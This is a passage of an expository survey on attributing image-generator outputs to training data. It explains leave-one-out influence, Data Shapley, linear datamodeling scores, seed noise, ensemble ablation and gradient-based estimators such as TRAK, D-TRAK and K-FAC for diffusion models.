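# Data Shapley and leave-one-out influence in image generative models

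## What it means to attribute a generated image to training data

Training data attribution is the attempt to work out how much each part of a training set contributed to the trained model's behaviour. For an image generator, the part may be a single photograph or painting, or everything that one artist supplied. The behaviour may be one generated picture or the overall quality of the output. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual aim as finding the training images that most influenced a given output. The paper applies this to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images.

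Artists and other data suppliers have an interest in attribution scores because credit or payment might one day depend on them. Developers would like to use them to find the training images responsible for bad output. Leave-one-out (LOO) influence is the change in the model when one item is removed from the full training set. The Data Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average change from adding that item to subsets of the other data, small and large. Both definitions require choosing what counts as an item and which number represents the model's behaviour, and the sensible choices depend on how image generators work.

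### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Most recent work on image generators concerns diffusion models. At each training step the program takes a training image x, picks a noise level t at random and mixes the image with random noise ε. A neural network receives the noisy mixture and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The squared error of that prediction, averaged over noise levels and noise patterns, is the diffusion loss of the image:

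L(x; θ) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where x_t = √ā_t · x + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and ε_θ for its prediction. The number ā_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at the highest noise level. Training adjusts θ step by step to lower the average loss over the training images. A text-to-image model works the same way, except that the network also receives an encoded caption.

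To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, removes some of the predicted noise, and repeats. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, for example, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained with 1,000 noise levels and generated images in 50 steps.

A trained model generates images using its parameters, without accessing the training images. The parameters combine the effects of all the training images, with no separate record of each one. The direct way to measure one image's effect is to train another model without it and compare the two models' outputs. A fair comparison uses the same starting noise (in practice, the same random seed) for both, because different noise gives a different picture even from the same model.

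In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) deleted a random 40% of the training data, retrained from scratch, and got strikingly similar images from the same noise seeds. This similarity makes it possible to compare outputs before and after training data is removed. It also suggests that most individual training images have very little effect on any one output.

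### Players, coalitions and utility

The player is the unit that receives a score. Zheng and colleagues scored single images. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored contributors, each of whom stands for a group of images. The contributors were 258 Post-Impressionist artists in one experiment, 50 celebrities in a set of portraits in another, and 20 labellers, one for each class of a small photo collection, in a third. Scoring contributors requires deciding which images belong to whom. In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) assigned to each artist all the images whose captions contained one of that artist's tags, such as "Van Gogh" or "vanGogh".

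Both groups warn that adding up the scores of a contributor's individual images can miss the contributor's real effect. For example, removing any one of forty similar sunflower paintings may have little effect on a generated image, even when removing all forty would have a large effect.

A coalition S is any subset of the players. Its utility, v(S), is a single number measured on a model trained only on the data of the players in S. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in utility when that player joins. If a model trained on artists A and B reaches a utility of 5.0, and a model trained on A, B and C reaches 5.4, then C's marginal contribution to the coalition of A and B is 0.4. A player's marginal contribution can be negative, and it can differ between coalitions.

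In these terms, LOO influence is a player's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other players. The Data Shapley value averages the player's marginal contributions over every coalition that can be formed from the others, giving each coalition size equal total weight.

Researchers decide separately what v measures. For a local property, which concerns one generated image, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* that the most natural question is how the training data changed the probability of generating that image. This probability takes a lot of compute to calculate for diffusion models, so researchers use stand-ins. The most common is the generated image's diffusion loss, negated so that higher is better. Others are a lower bound on the log-probability and the probability of the whole sequence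 of denoising steps that led to the image.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that when the training set was large enough, the log-probability of a generated image barely changed, whichever half of the data they removed. If this log-probability is used as the utility, there is little variation for any score to divide among the training data.

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, raise a different objection to the loss, that it can change without a matching change in the picture. They take one network trained on all the data and another trained without the image in question, run both on noisy copies of the generated picture, and average the squared difference between their outputs. This fits the scheme above if v(S) is minus the average squared difference between the outputs of the model trained on S and those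 of the full model. The resulting LOO influence can never be negative, so it does not distinguish training images that moved the output towards its final form from those that moved it away.

A global property concerns the model's whole output, and measuring it means generating many images. The common ones are:

- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the distance between generated and real images in the feature space of a trained classifier, with each set summarised by its mean and covariance. Lower is better.
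- Inception Score, which is high when a classifier is confident about each generated image and the images together spread over many classes. The formula is the exponential of the average divergence between the class probabilities for one image and those for the whole set.
- Diversity, which Lin and colleagues computed by sorting generated faces into 20 clusters and taking the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, of the share p_k in each. It peaks at log 20, about 3.0, when the clusters are equally full.
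- Aesthetic score, the output of a model that predicts how pleasing people find a picture. Lin and colleagues generated 50 images and took the 90th percentile, on the reasoning that users keep the best ones.

A high utility can be undesirable. Lu and colleagues treated ten hospitals as players in a generator of skin images and defined v(S) as the correlation between two classifiers' outputs on the generated images, one for the patient's sex and one for melanoma. This correlation should be close to zero, so a large score means that a hospital's data contributed to an unwanted correlation.

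The ranking of contributors can change depending on whether the property being attributed is local to one image or global to the model. For example, a painter whose work influenced a particular picture may add nothing to the diversity of the model's outputs, while an artist with an unusual palette may increase that diversity without influencing the picture.

### One model or the average over many

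Training starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models and different values of v(S). The marginal contribution of a single image among tens of thousands may well be smaller than this variation between runs.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a distribution that depends on the data, and defines influence as a change in that distribution. The usual practice of averaging over runs captures only the shift in the mean. In the paper's small regression problem, removing one training point moved the average prediction most, while removing a different point changed the distribution most. Removing the second point left the average roughly the same but made the predictions much more uncertain.

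Acting on influence scores from one training run is risky. *f-INE* (2025) reports that several standard influence estimates identify different data as influential when only the shuffling of the training set changes, and warns that deleting data that seems useless in one run may hurt the next. Whether to use the score from a single run or the average across runs depends on the purpose. If someone complains about an image from a released model, the score from that model's run is the relevant one. Someone deciding which data to buy for future training should probably use the average.

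### How researchers test a score

Researchers can rarely compute the exact values for comparison, so they test scores by whether they predict what happens on retraining. The most common measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws M random subsets of the n players, each containing a fixed fraction α of them, trains a model on each subset and measures its utility. The prediction for a subset is simply the sum of its members' scores τ_i:

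g(S) = Σ τ_i over the players i in S

LDS = ρ( [v(S_1), …, v(S_M)], [g(S_1), …, g(S_M)] ), with every subset of size α · n

The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two lists have the same order and −1 when they have opposite orders. Papers often report it as a percentage.

Suppose there are four artists with scores A = 5, B = 3, C = 1 and D = 0, and α is 0.5, so each subset holds two of them. Three subsets come up:

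| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Utility after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| B, C | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| C, D | 1 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1. Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 1) / (3 × 8) = 0.5, an LDS of 50%. Three subsets are far too few in practice because the correlation can take only four values. Lin and colleagues used 100 subsets at each of the fractions 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Zheng and colleagues trained three models per subset and averaged them to reduce the noise from random training.

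Doubling every score doesn't change the LDS, and neither does adding the same amount to each, because all the subsets have the same size. A high LDS therefore supports a ranking but cannot show that one artist deserves twice the payment of another. The prediction for each subset is also the sum of its players' scores, so even the best possible scores may have an LDS below 1 when players' data overlap or depend on each other. The choice of α also affects the comparison between Data Shapley and LOO influence. LOO influence measures the effect of removing one player from the full training set, while an LDS with α = 0.5 tests predictions about models trained on half the players. LOO influence may therefore have a low LDS because marginal contributions change with the size of the coalition, even if the LOO values are accurate.

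The other standard check is the removal test, in which researchers delete the top-ranked players, retrain the model and measure how much it changes. Liu and colleagues generated a fixed set of pictures, deleted the training images that ranked in the top 2% for any of them, retrained from scratch and regenerated the pictures from the same noise. They compared the changes with those from deleting an equal number of images at random. They summarized the comparison with the AUC, the chance that a picture from the targeted deletion changed more than one from the random deletion, so 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect separation.

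For contributors and global properties, the outcome is the relative change in utility. Lin and colleagues retrained without the top 40% of contributors, and again with only the top 60%. Lu and colleagues also deleted the lowest-ranked players, whose removal should do little harm or even help if the ranking method is good.

A removal test checks only one end of the ranking and measures the joint effect of everything deleted. A method can therefore pass by finding a thousand images that matter together, even if none would matter alone.

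Another option is to build cases where the answer is known in advance. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) describes tuning an existing model on a few exemplar images, then checking whether a method can pick those exemplars out from the original training data.

### Influence and resemblance

People tend to look for the source of a generated picture among the training images that resemble it. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, call this visual analysis and contrast it with counterfactual analysis, which compares the picture with what would have been generated if a data source had not existed. A data source affects the picture through the training images and then through the model's parameters, which produce the picture from starting noise. Visual analysis compares the picture with the training images without tracing the steps that connect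 them.

Some methods rely on resemblance by design. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes comparing small patches of the generated image with patches of the training images, which is useful when the model is closed because it requires no access to the model. But two models trained on different subsets of a collection could produce the same image, and comparing that image with the whole collection would give the same attribution for both models.

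Dai and Gifford found only limited agreement between the training images most similar to a generated image and those that most influenced it. With training sets of 384 small images, they retrained a model without each image in turn. For 283 of 1,024 generated images, the eight most similar training images and the eight most influential ones shared at least one image; chance would give about 159. The agreement weakened as training sets grew. For a model trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, removing some training images very close to the generated digit made no perceptible difference. These larger experiments combined networks trained on different parts of the data, so that switching off some of them removed one source without retraining.

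Liu and colleagues applied their removal test to rankings of training images by similarity in CLIP and DINO, two networks that turn images into vectors. On a collection of paintings, these rankings had AUCs of 0.59 and 0.57, compared with 0.89 for their own influence estimate. On captioned photographs the gap was much smaller, with 0.70 and 0.73 against 0.78. When they measured the change in those photographs by CLIP similarity alone, both similarity rankings did slightly better than the influence estimate, perhaps because the rankings and the measurement depend on the same kind of likeness.

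A training image's resemblance to the generated image also doesn't show whether its influence is positive or negative. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports that training images with positive influence tend to look like the generated image, but that those with negative influence also look increasingly like it towards the end of the denoising process.

Liu and colleagues caution that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to payment. A generated image may also show no influence from any single source. Dai and Gifford trained a generator of black-and-white digits on nearly 60,000 images divided among 190 sources. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, removing any one source changed no pixels. Dai and Gifford did not try removing several sources together.

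## Leave-one-out influence by retraining

With N as the set of all n players, the leave-one-out influence of player i compares the utilities of two trained models:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

The second training set leaves out one image if the player is an image, or all of a contributor's images if the player is a contributor. In the latter case, the score belongs to those images as a group. Suppose a generator trained on the work of three artists, A, B and C, has an aesthetic score of 5.4, and retraining without A, B or C gives 5.1, 5.3 or 5.5, respectively. Then A's influence is 0.3, B's is 0.1 and C's is −0.1, so the generator would score slightly higher without C.

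The LOO score measures what would change if only one item were missing. This is useful to an artist who wants to withdraw from a collection that will otherwise stay the same, or to a developer who is thinking of dropping one supplier. It does not measure what the artist's work would add to a smaller collection. The scores also need not add up to the model's total utility, which makes them awkward to use for dividing a fixed payment.

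Scoring n players exactly takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full data and one with each player left out. That means 21 runs for the 20 labellers in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, 259 for their 258 artists, and 50,001 for a collection of 50,000 single images. These counts assume one run per training set, which usually isn't enough.

### Training noise

Because training is random, part of any measured difference has nothing to do with the missing item. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the result of one run as F(S) + ε(S), where F(S) is the average over many runs on the data S and ε(S) is the deviation of this particular run. With one run per training set, the measured influence is then

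F(N) − F(N without i) + ε(N) − ε(N without i)

The deviation of the full run, ε(N), shifts every player's score by the same amount. It can turn a small positive influence negative, but it cannot change the ranking, so the full run is unnecessary if only the ranking is needed. The deviation of each reduced run affects only one player's score, so these deviations can reorder the players.

In the example above, artist A leads artist B by 0.2. If the aesthetic score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two reduced runs has a standard deviation of about 0.71. With normally distributed noise, a single run per artist would put A ahead of B only about 61% of the time. Averaging 50 runs per artist reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.1, half the gap. If the gap were one tenth as large, reaching the same ratio would take 5,000 runs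 per artist.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls the leave-one-out effect averaged over training runs the "expected leave-one-out score". It also notes that removing a group of examples has a more stable effect than removing one, which favours scoring each contributor's images as a group over scoring single images.

Vary and colleagues measured the noise for an image classifier and two language models. They divided the variance due to training noise by the variance due to the choice of a random training subset, and call this ratio λ. The median over test examples was 3.43 for the image classifier, 0.39 for a model that predicts text and 0.19 for one that judges whether a sentence answers a question. Noise of this kind weakens the correlation between any set of predictions and the retraining results:

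measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R), with R runs per subset

At λ = 3.43, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only 0.48 with results from one run per subset, and 0.77 with five runs per subset. These subsets differed in many examples. Removing only one example shrinks the signal but not the noise, so λ must be much larger for LOO influence. If λ were 100, perfect scores would have a correlation of 0.10 with the results of single runs, and reaching 0.9 would take about 430 runs per player.

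In their paper on distributional attribution, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, retrained it with single examples removed, and compared the results with the predictions of a method that differentiates through the training run. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds for each removed example. Earlier researchers had concluded from such low correlations that attribution methods cannot predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out still works, but its results are noisy.

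Averaging over seeds quickly increases the number of training runs. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on gradient-based attribution for language models, used 1,024 training sequences and removed only 50 of them, one at a time. Training with 50 seeds on the full data and 50 seeds for each removal took 2,550 runs. Scoring all 1,024 sequences this way would have taken 51,250.

### Fixing the seed

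A remedy that takes less compute is to use the same random choices in the full run and the reduced runs: the starting parameters, the order of images and, for a diffusion model, the noise levels and noise patterns for each image. If the deviations of two runs have variance σ² each and correlation r, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r), which approaches 0 as r approaches 1.

If the training program simply skips the removed image, every later image moves up one place and all the following batches change. In the experiment in *LoRIF*, removing a sequence reduced its batch from eight to seven and left the other batches unchanged. In the retraining experiment described below, Dai and Gifford replaced the removed image with an all-black one, so strictly speaking they measured the effect of replacement rather than removal.

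With a fixed seed, retraining also shows how a specific model would have turned out without the image, rather than how a newly trained model would behave on average. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits an attribution method's expected error into two parts. The first is the gap between the method's prediction and the average outcome over runs, which a better method can reduce. The second is the scatter of individual runs around that average, which no method can predict from the data. Once all the random choices are fixed, the scatter is zero. Repeating the paired comparison with many seeds and averaging the results measures the average effect instead.

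A shared seed doesn't guarantee that two runs stay close, though. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) took two copies of a network early in training, changed as little as one weight in one of them, and continued training both with identical random choices. The copies reliably ended up as different networks, but the same change made later in training had much less effect. Kwok and colleagues changed the weights directly, but leaving out an image also changes them slightly as soon as its batch comes up, which happens early in a run that goes through the data many times. A single-seed LOO influence may therefore be exact for its own run and still consist largely of divergence that another seed would not reproduce.

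Starting from a trained model should help. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained classifiers and language models orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although stability varied a lot between tasks. If this carries over to diffusion models, fixed seeds should work better for artists whose images are used to fine-tune an existing generator than for images in its original training set. Gradient methods that follow one fixed run have a related difficulty. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports an LDS of 0.17 to 0.22 over a full training run, against 0.86 to 0.99 over 100-step windows in a larger model.

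Some samplers add fresh noise at every denoising step as well as at the start, so a LOO comparison of images also has to repeat the whole sequence of noise or use a sampler that adds none after the start. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) compares faces generated by two models trained on different data. Pairs of faces that shared the injected noise had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical up to brightness scale, and pairs that did not share it averaged 0.02. When the injected noise was shared, the starting noise made little difference (0.93 if it was the same, 0.89 if it was different).

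### Removing a source without retraining

Dai and Gifford avoid the n + 1 runs by building a generator from which they can remove any source after training. It is an ensemble of diffusion networks, each trained separately on its own subset of the data. At every denoising step, all the networks receive the same noisy image, and the program averages their predictions. To remove a source, Dai and Gifford switch off every network that trained on it and generate the picture again from the same noise. They call the result an ablation-based counterfactual. The new picture cannot depend on the removed source because none of the remaining networks trained on it.

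The selections have to be such that removing one source never removes another completely. Dai and Gifford give each source a different codeword, a row of 0s and 1s with one position for each network, and a network trains on the source if its position holds a 1. All codewords have the same number of 1s. Four networks with two 1s per codeword are enough for six sources:

| Source | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
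|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing A switches off networks 1 and 2, leaving networks 3 and 4, which between them trained on all the other sources. Whichever source is removed, the remaining networks cover all the others. Removing A would also remove another source only if every network trained on that source was also trained on A. Since every source has the same number of networks, the two sources would then have identical codewords.

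With n networks, the number of codewords with half their positions set to 1 grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. Sixteen networks provide 12,870 codewords, and 22 provide 705,432. Doubling the number of sources therefore requires about one more network, so roughly log N networks suffice for N sources. For a collection of 50,000 images, Dai and Gifford trained 22 networks instead of 50,001.

Generation still takes a lot of computation, because every source needs its own regenerated picture. The full set of counterfactuals was computed for only six generated pictures from each of the two collections of 50,000 photographs. The ensembles generated images of roughly normal quality. On 50,000 paintings, the ensemble had an FID of 6.7, compared with 6.5 for a single network. The ensemble did better on 8,192 handwritten digits, at 2.0 against 3.7, but worse on the smallest training sets.

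Ablation removes every trace of the source, but it only approximates retraining the ensemble without that source. Retraining would keep all the networks, while ablation usually switches off half of them and so loses part of what the ensemble learned from the other sources. The change in the picture therefore combines the effects of losing the source and losing those networks.

So the method needs checking against real retraining, and Dai and Gifford did this in two ways. They treated each of ten classes of digits or clothing as a source, and compared ablation with models retrained without each class. The frequency of the missing class among the generated images fell by similar amounts. (One oddity was that pullovers seemed to become more common after retraining without pullovers, probably because the classifier that counted them confused them with shirts and dresses.)

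For single images, they compared an ensemble of 16 networks with 385 models retrained on 384 images, all with the same starting parameters and batch order. They again counted how many pictures had at least one training image among both their eight most influential and their eight most similar. Ablation gave an overlap for 272 of the 1,024 pictures, close to the 283 from retraining and well above the 159 expected by chance. On a second collection, the figures were 296 by ablation and 306 by retraining.

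This is weaker support than it may look, because both numbers compare influence with resemblance and neither compares ablation with retraining directly. Two methods can agree equally often with a list of lookalikes and still pick different images from it. The choice of method can also change the results considerably. Dai and Gifford's faster variant, differential ablation, uses derivatives to estimate the effect of switching off networks, and its lists overlapped with the lookalikes for 838 of the 1,024 pictures, far more than with ablation or retraining. The retraining results also come from a single seed, so some of the images at the top of those lists may be there because of noise.

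### Pictures that no single source explains

Dai and Gifford used the ensembles to examine how influence changes with training set size. They define the counterfactual radius of a generated picture as the largest distance between it and any of the pictures generated with one source removed. They call a picture unattributable if its radius is zero, meaning that removing any single source leaves it unchanged.

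Across 23 ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius shrank steadily as the training set grew. When Dai and Gifford measured distance in pixels, the probability of a trend this strong arising by chance was below one in 100 million. Extending the trend line to 100 million images, about 600 times the largest training set tested, gives a radius of about 7, a difference people would hardly see. The trend was weaker when they measured distance with networks trained to compare images. It was statistically significant at the 5% level for two of these measures (p = 0.0002 and 0.02) but not for the other two (p = 0.06 and 0.14).

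A radius of exactly zero is likely only when pixels can take few values, as in the generator of black-and-white digits, which produced 14 unattributable pictures out of 3,731. For ordinary images, Dai and Gifford propose calling a picture "nearly unattributable" if its radius is below a threshold that the user chooses. Each of the 190 sources for the digit generator held over 300 images, so removing a source was a larger change than removing one picture. But each network in the digit ensemble trained on only a tenth of the data, so removing a source switched off about two of the 20 networks, whereas the other ensembles would have lost half.

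The ensemble design makes the results harder to interpret. With tens of thousands of sources and 22 networks, one source makes up a tiny part of what each network learned. The change in a picture after ablation may then depend mostly on which 11 networks the codewords remove. If so, the shrinking radius mainly shows that networks trained on different halves of a large collection resemble one another. That would still imply that single images have little influence, but the ranking of sources at this scale would mean very little.

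Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they never remove several sources together, so a radius of zero means only that each source is dispensable when all the others are present. The picture still depends on the training data as a whole, since a model with no training data could not have generated it. They suggest that unattributable pictures might escape copyright rules that depend on access to a work, because generating such a picture requires no access to any particular training image. This argument covers only one work at a time, so it would not help a developer accused of copying from several sources that could replace one another.

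### Whether influence vanishes in larger models

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of diffusion models on face collections with no image in common, then generated faces from the same noise. With up to 100 training images each, the models reproduced their own training images and so gave different faces. With 100,000 each, they generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled anything in either training set. Removing a single image from a set that large should change a generated face even less than replacing the whole set did.

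Later work has repeated the result in other settings. *Galaxy Imaging with Generative Models* (2025) reports that two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 galaxy images produced almost identical outputs, while models trained on 100 images each produced clearly different ones. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes the agreement between independently trained models as robust across network designs, training procedures and samplers. The experiment in which Serrà and colleagues deleted 40% of the data is also consistent with this result.

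*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) provides evidence against complete convergence by comparing the directions in which two models trained on separate data move the same slightly noisy image. When each model had at most 1,000 training images, the cosine similarity of these directions fell towards 0 at low noise. With 10,000 or more, it was much higher, but its minimum levelled off at around 0.55 to 0.60. The last denoising steps settle a picture's fine detail, so individual training images may still influence that detail after the overall composition has stopped depending on them.

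Emmerling and colleagues trained two models on only 500 butterfly photographs each, with no photographs in common, and the models generated highly similar butterflies as long as they shared the injected noise. So if an output changes little when an image is removed and the model is retrained, that doesn't by itself show that the training set was large enough to make the image dispensable. The shared noise may account for much of the similarity.

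None of these experiments retrains a large text-to-image model with one image removed from its training set. Most use a single kind of picture, such as faces or galaxies, where any one image has thousands of close substitutes. A web-scale collection also contains people, places and styles that appear in only a few images, and a prompt can name one of them. A single training image could well still have a large influence on pictures of these subjects.

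## Estimating leave-one-out influence from gradients

Retraining a generator once per training image is impractical except on very small datasets, so most attribution methods use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing an image. They calculate how slightly reducing the image's weight in the training loss would change the model, then extrapolate to removing the image completely.

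### The influence function

Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n training images, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(x_j; θ). Wang and colleagues derive the effect of removing image x_i in four steps:

1. Subtract a small multiple ε of the image's loss, so that training minimises R(θ) − ε · L(x_i; θ). Setting ε = 1/n cancels the image's term in the sum, which removes the image.
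2. At the new minimum θ_ε the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ_ε) = ε · ∇L(x_i; θ_ε).
3. For a small shift, ∇R(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ*. If g_i is the gradient of the image's loss at θ*, the parameters shift by about ε · H⁻¹ g_i.
4. If g_q is the gradient of the generated picture's loss, that loss changes by about g_q multiplied by the shift.

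With ε = 1/n, and with the negated loss of the generated picture as the utility, the result is

LOO(i) ≈ (1/n) · g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

A positive value means that removing the training image would raise the loss on the generated image. The inverse Hessian makes the parameter shift larger in directions that the rest of the data constrain less.

A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates how accurate the extrapolation is. Minimising the average squared error on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 sets θ to their mean, 3. The Hessian is 2, and the gradient of the loss for the number 6 is −2 × (6 − 3) = −6. The predicted shift on removing 6 is (1/3) × (−6) / 2 = −1, but the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true shift is −1.5. The error arises because removing one of three numbers is not a small change. Dividing the prediction by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage (here 1/3), gives the exact shift. With 50,000 numbers,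 the correction would be negligible.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse, but neither is guaranteed for a neural network. Zheng and colleagues note that inverting the Hessian of a deep network is numerically unstable. The Hessian is also far too large to store. The generator of small photographs in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* has 35.7 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ entries. Even a perfect calculation would describe only a small change to the current parameters, whereas retraining from scratch might produce very different ones.

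Multiplying the two gradients without the Hessian works badly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, the same paper reports an LDS of only 0.7% for this method on generated images. TracIn, which sums such products over checkpoints saved during training, reached 1.0%. Most methods therefore replace H with an approximation built from products of first derivatives, and they differ mainly in how they compress it.

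### TRAK

Park and colleagues introduced TRAK in 2023 for classifiers. It shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the procedure is to train S models, each on a random part of the data (or on all of it), and do the following for each model s:

- Compute the gradient of the chosen output f for every training image and for the query, the picture that needs explaining.
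- Multiply each gradient by a random matrix P_s to get a short vector, φ_s(x) = P_sᵀ ∇f(x; θ_s), with k entries instead of millions.
- Stack the training images' vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ_s.

The score of training image i for a query x is

TRAK(i) = [average over s of φ_s(x)ᵀ (Φ_sᵀ Φ_s)⁻¹ φ_s(x_i)] × [average over s of Q_s(x_i)]

This formula has the same form as the influence function, with Φ_sᵀΦ_s in place of the Hessian. With k = 4,096, the matrix to invert has about 17 million entries. The factor Q is the derivative of the training loss with respect to f. For a classifier, f is the log-odds of the correct class, and Q is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong classes, so training images that it classifies correctly with high confidence contribute little to the estimate.

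TRAK's formula approximates LOO influence, the change in f after removing one training example. But TRAK averages over several models, and if each is trained on only part of the data, some were never trained on the image whose influence is being estimated. The average then describes a typical model trained on part of the data better than it describes the model that generated the picture.

### Adapting TRAK to diffusion models

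*The Journey, Not the Destination*, also from 2023, applied TRAK to diffusion models. Its method, Journey-TRAK, uses the noisy intermediate pictures from the denoising process as queries and gives each training image a separate score at each step, so the scores can show when in the process an image mattered. They estimate how removing an image would change the loss at an intermediate state, which may differ from its effect on the finished picture. In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues deleted each method's 4,000 top-ranked images and retrained the model. The finished picture's loss rose less for Journey-TRAK than for TRAK, but the pixels of the regenerated picture changed somewhat more, with a mean squared difference of 0.054 against 0.048 (0.041 for random deletion).

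Zheng and colleagues instead attributed the finished image. They first used the diffusion loss as both the training loss and the output f, which makes the factor Q equal to 1 for every image. They then found by accident that gradients of other functions gave better rankings, even though the LDS still tested predictions of the ordinary diffusion loss. They call the generalised method D-TRAK. Its best-known version uses the squared norm of the predicted noise, ‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², which is not compared with the noise actually added to the image.

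On 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, with gradients averaged over 1,000 noise levels, the squared output had an LDS of 23.9% for generated pictures, compared with 15.5% for the diffusion loss. The plain average of the network's output values also did better than the diffusion loss, at 21.5%, while the weighted loss that corresponds to a bound on the log-probability did much worse, at 5.8%. The squared output also needed less computation, since with 10 noise levels it scored 16.2%, slightly higher than the diffusion loss with 1,000.

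Zheng and colleagues offered no satisfactory explanation for this. The derivation of the influence function requires g_i to be the gradient of the loss that training minimised, but D-TRAK uses the gradient of a different function. Its scores are therefore hard to interpret as estimates of LOO influence, although they predict the results of retraining on random halves of the data better than estimates that follow the derivation.

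Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, traced part of the problem to the diffusion loss itself. The loss measures how far each model's prediction is from the true noise, so two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions. Suppose the true noise in two pixels is (1, 1), the full model predicts (1, 0), and the model trained without one image predicts (0, 1). Both losses are 1, so the change in loss is zero. The squared outputs are also both 1, so the function used in D-TRAK misses the change as well. The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) compares the two predictions directly:

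DAS(i) ≈ average over t and ε of ‖ε_θ(x̂_t, t) − ε_θ′(x̂_t, t)‖²

Here x̂ is the generated picture and θ′ is the set of parameters after retraining without image i. In the example, the squared difference is 2. To avoid retraining, Lin, Tao and colleagues approximate the change in output as a linear function of the change in parameters. They estimate the change in parameters with one step of Newton's method, including the leverage correction from the example with three numbers.

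DAS therefore explicitly estimates LOO influence, but its scores are never negative, so they do not show the direction of an image's influence. Like TRAK, it uses random projection and needs long preparation. Liu and colleagues needed 18 hours on one H100 GPU to compute and store the projected gradients for CIFAR-10, and 38 hours for 118,287 captioned photographs. After that, each query took a fraction of a second.

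### Structured curvature instead of random projection

In their 2024 paper on influence functions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the full gradients and simplified the curvature matrix instead. Their method, K-FAC influence, uses the structure of the network's layers. In a linear layer with inputs a and output gradients b, the gradient of the weights is the outer product b aᵀ. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature by two small matrices: A, the average of a aᵀ, and B, the average of b bᵀ. The layer's contribution to the influence of image i is then

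(a_qᵀ A⁻¹ a_i) × (b_qᵀ B⁻¹ b_i)

where the subscript q marks the generated picture. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full curvature block would have about 348 billion entries, while A and B together have 1.2 million.

The method uses the gradients of the diffusion loss for the generated picture and for each training image to estimate how removing each training image would change the loss, or another stand-in for the picture's probability. It is the closest of the 2023 and 2024 methods to the original influence function, and it targets LOO influence. It ignores interactions between layers, and the factorisation is exact only if the products of the inputs are uncorrelated with the products of the output gradients. Without projection, the training gradients are too large to store, so the program has to recompute them for each new batch of queries.

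Liu and colleagues later varied the target and the curvature estimate separately, within their own method and on CIFAR-10. Differentiating the denoising loss instead of the network's summed output lowered the average AUC in the removal test from 0.835 to 0.757. Changing only the curvature estimate, to the type K-FAC influence uses, lowered it from 0.835 to 0.792. The choice of what to differentiate therefore seems to matter more than the choice of curvature estimate, which fits the earlier experience with D-TRAK.

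### Unlearning the generated picture

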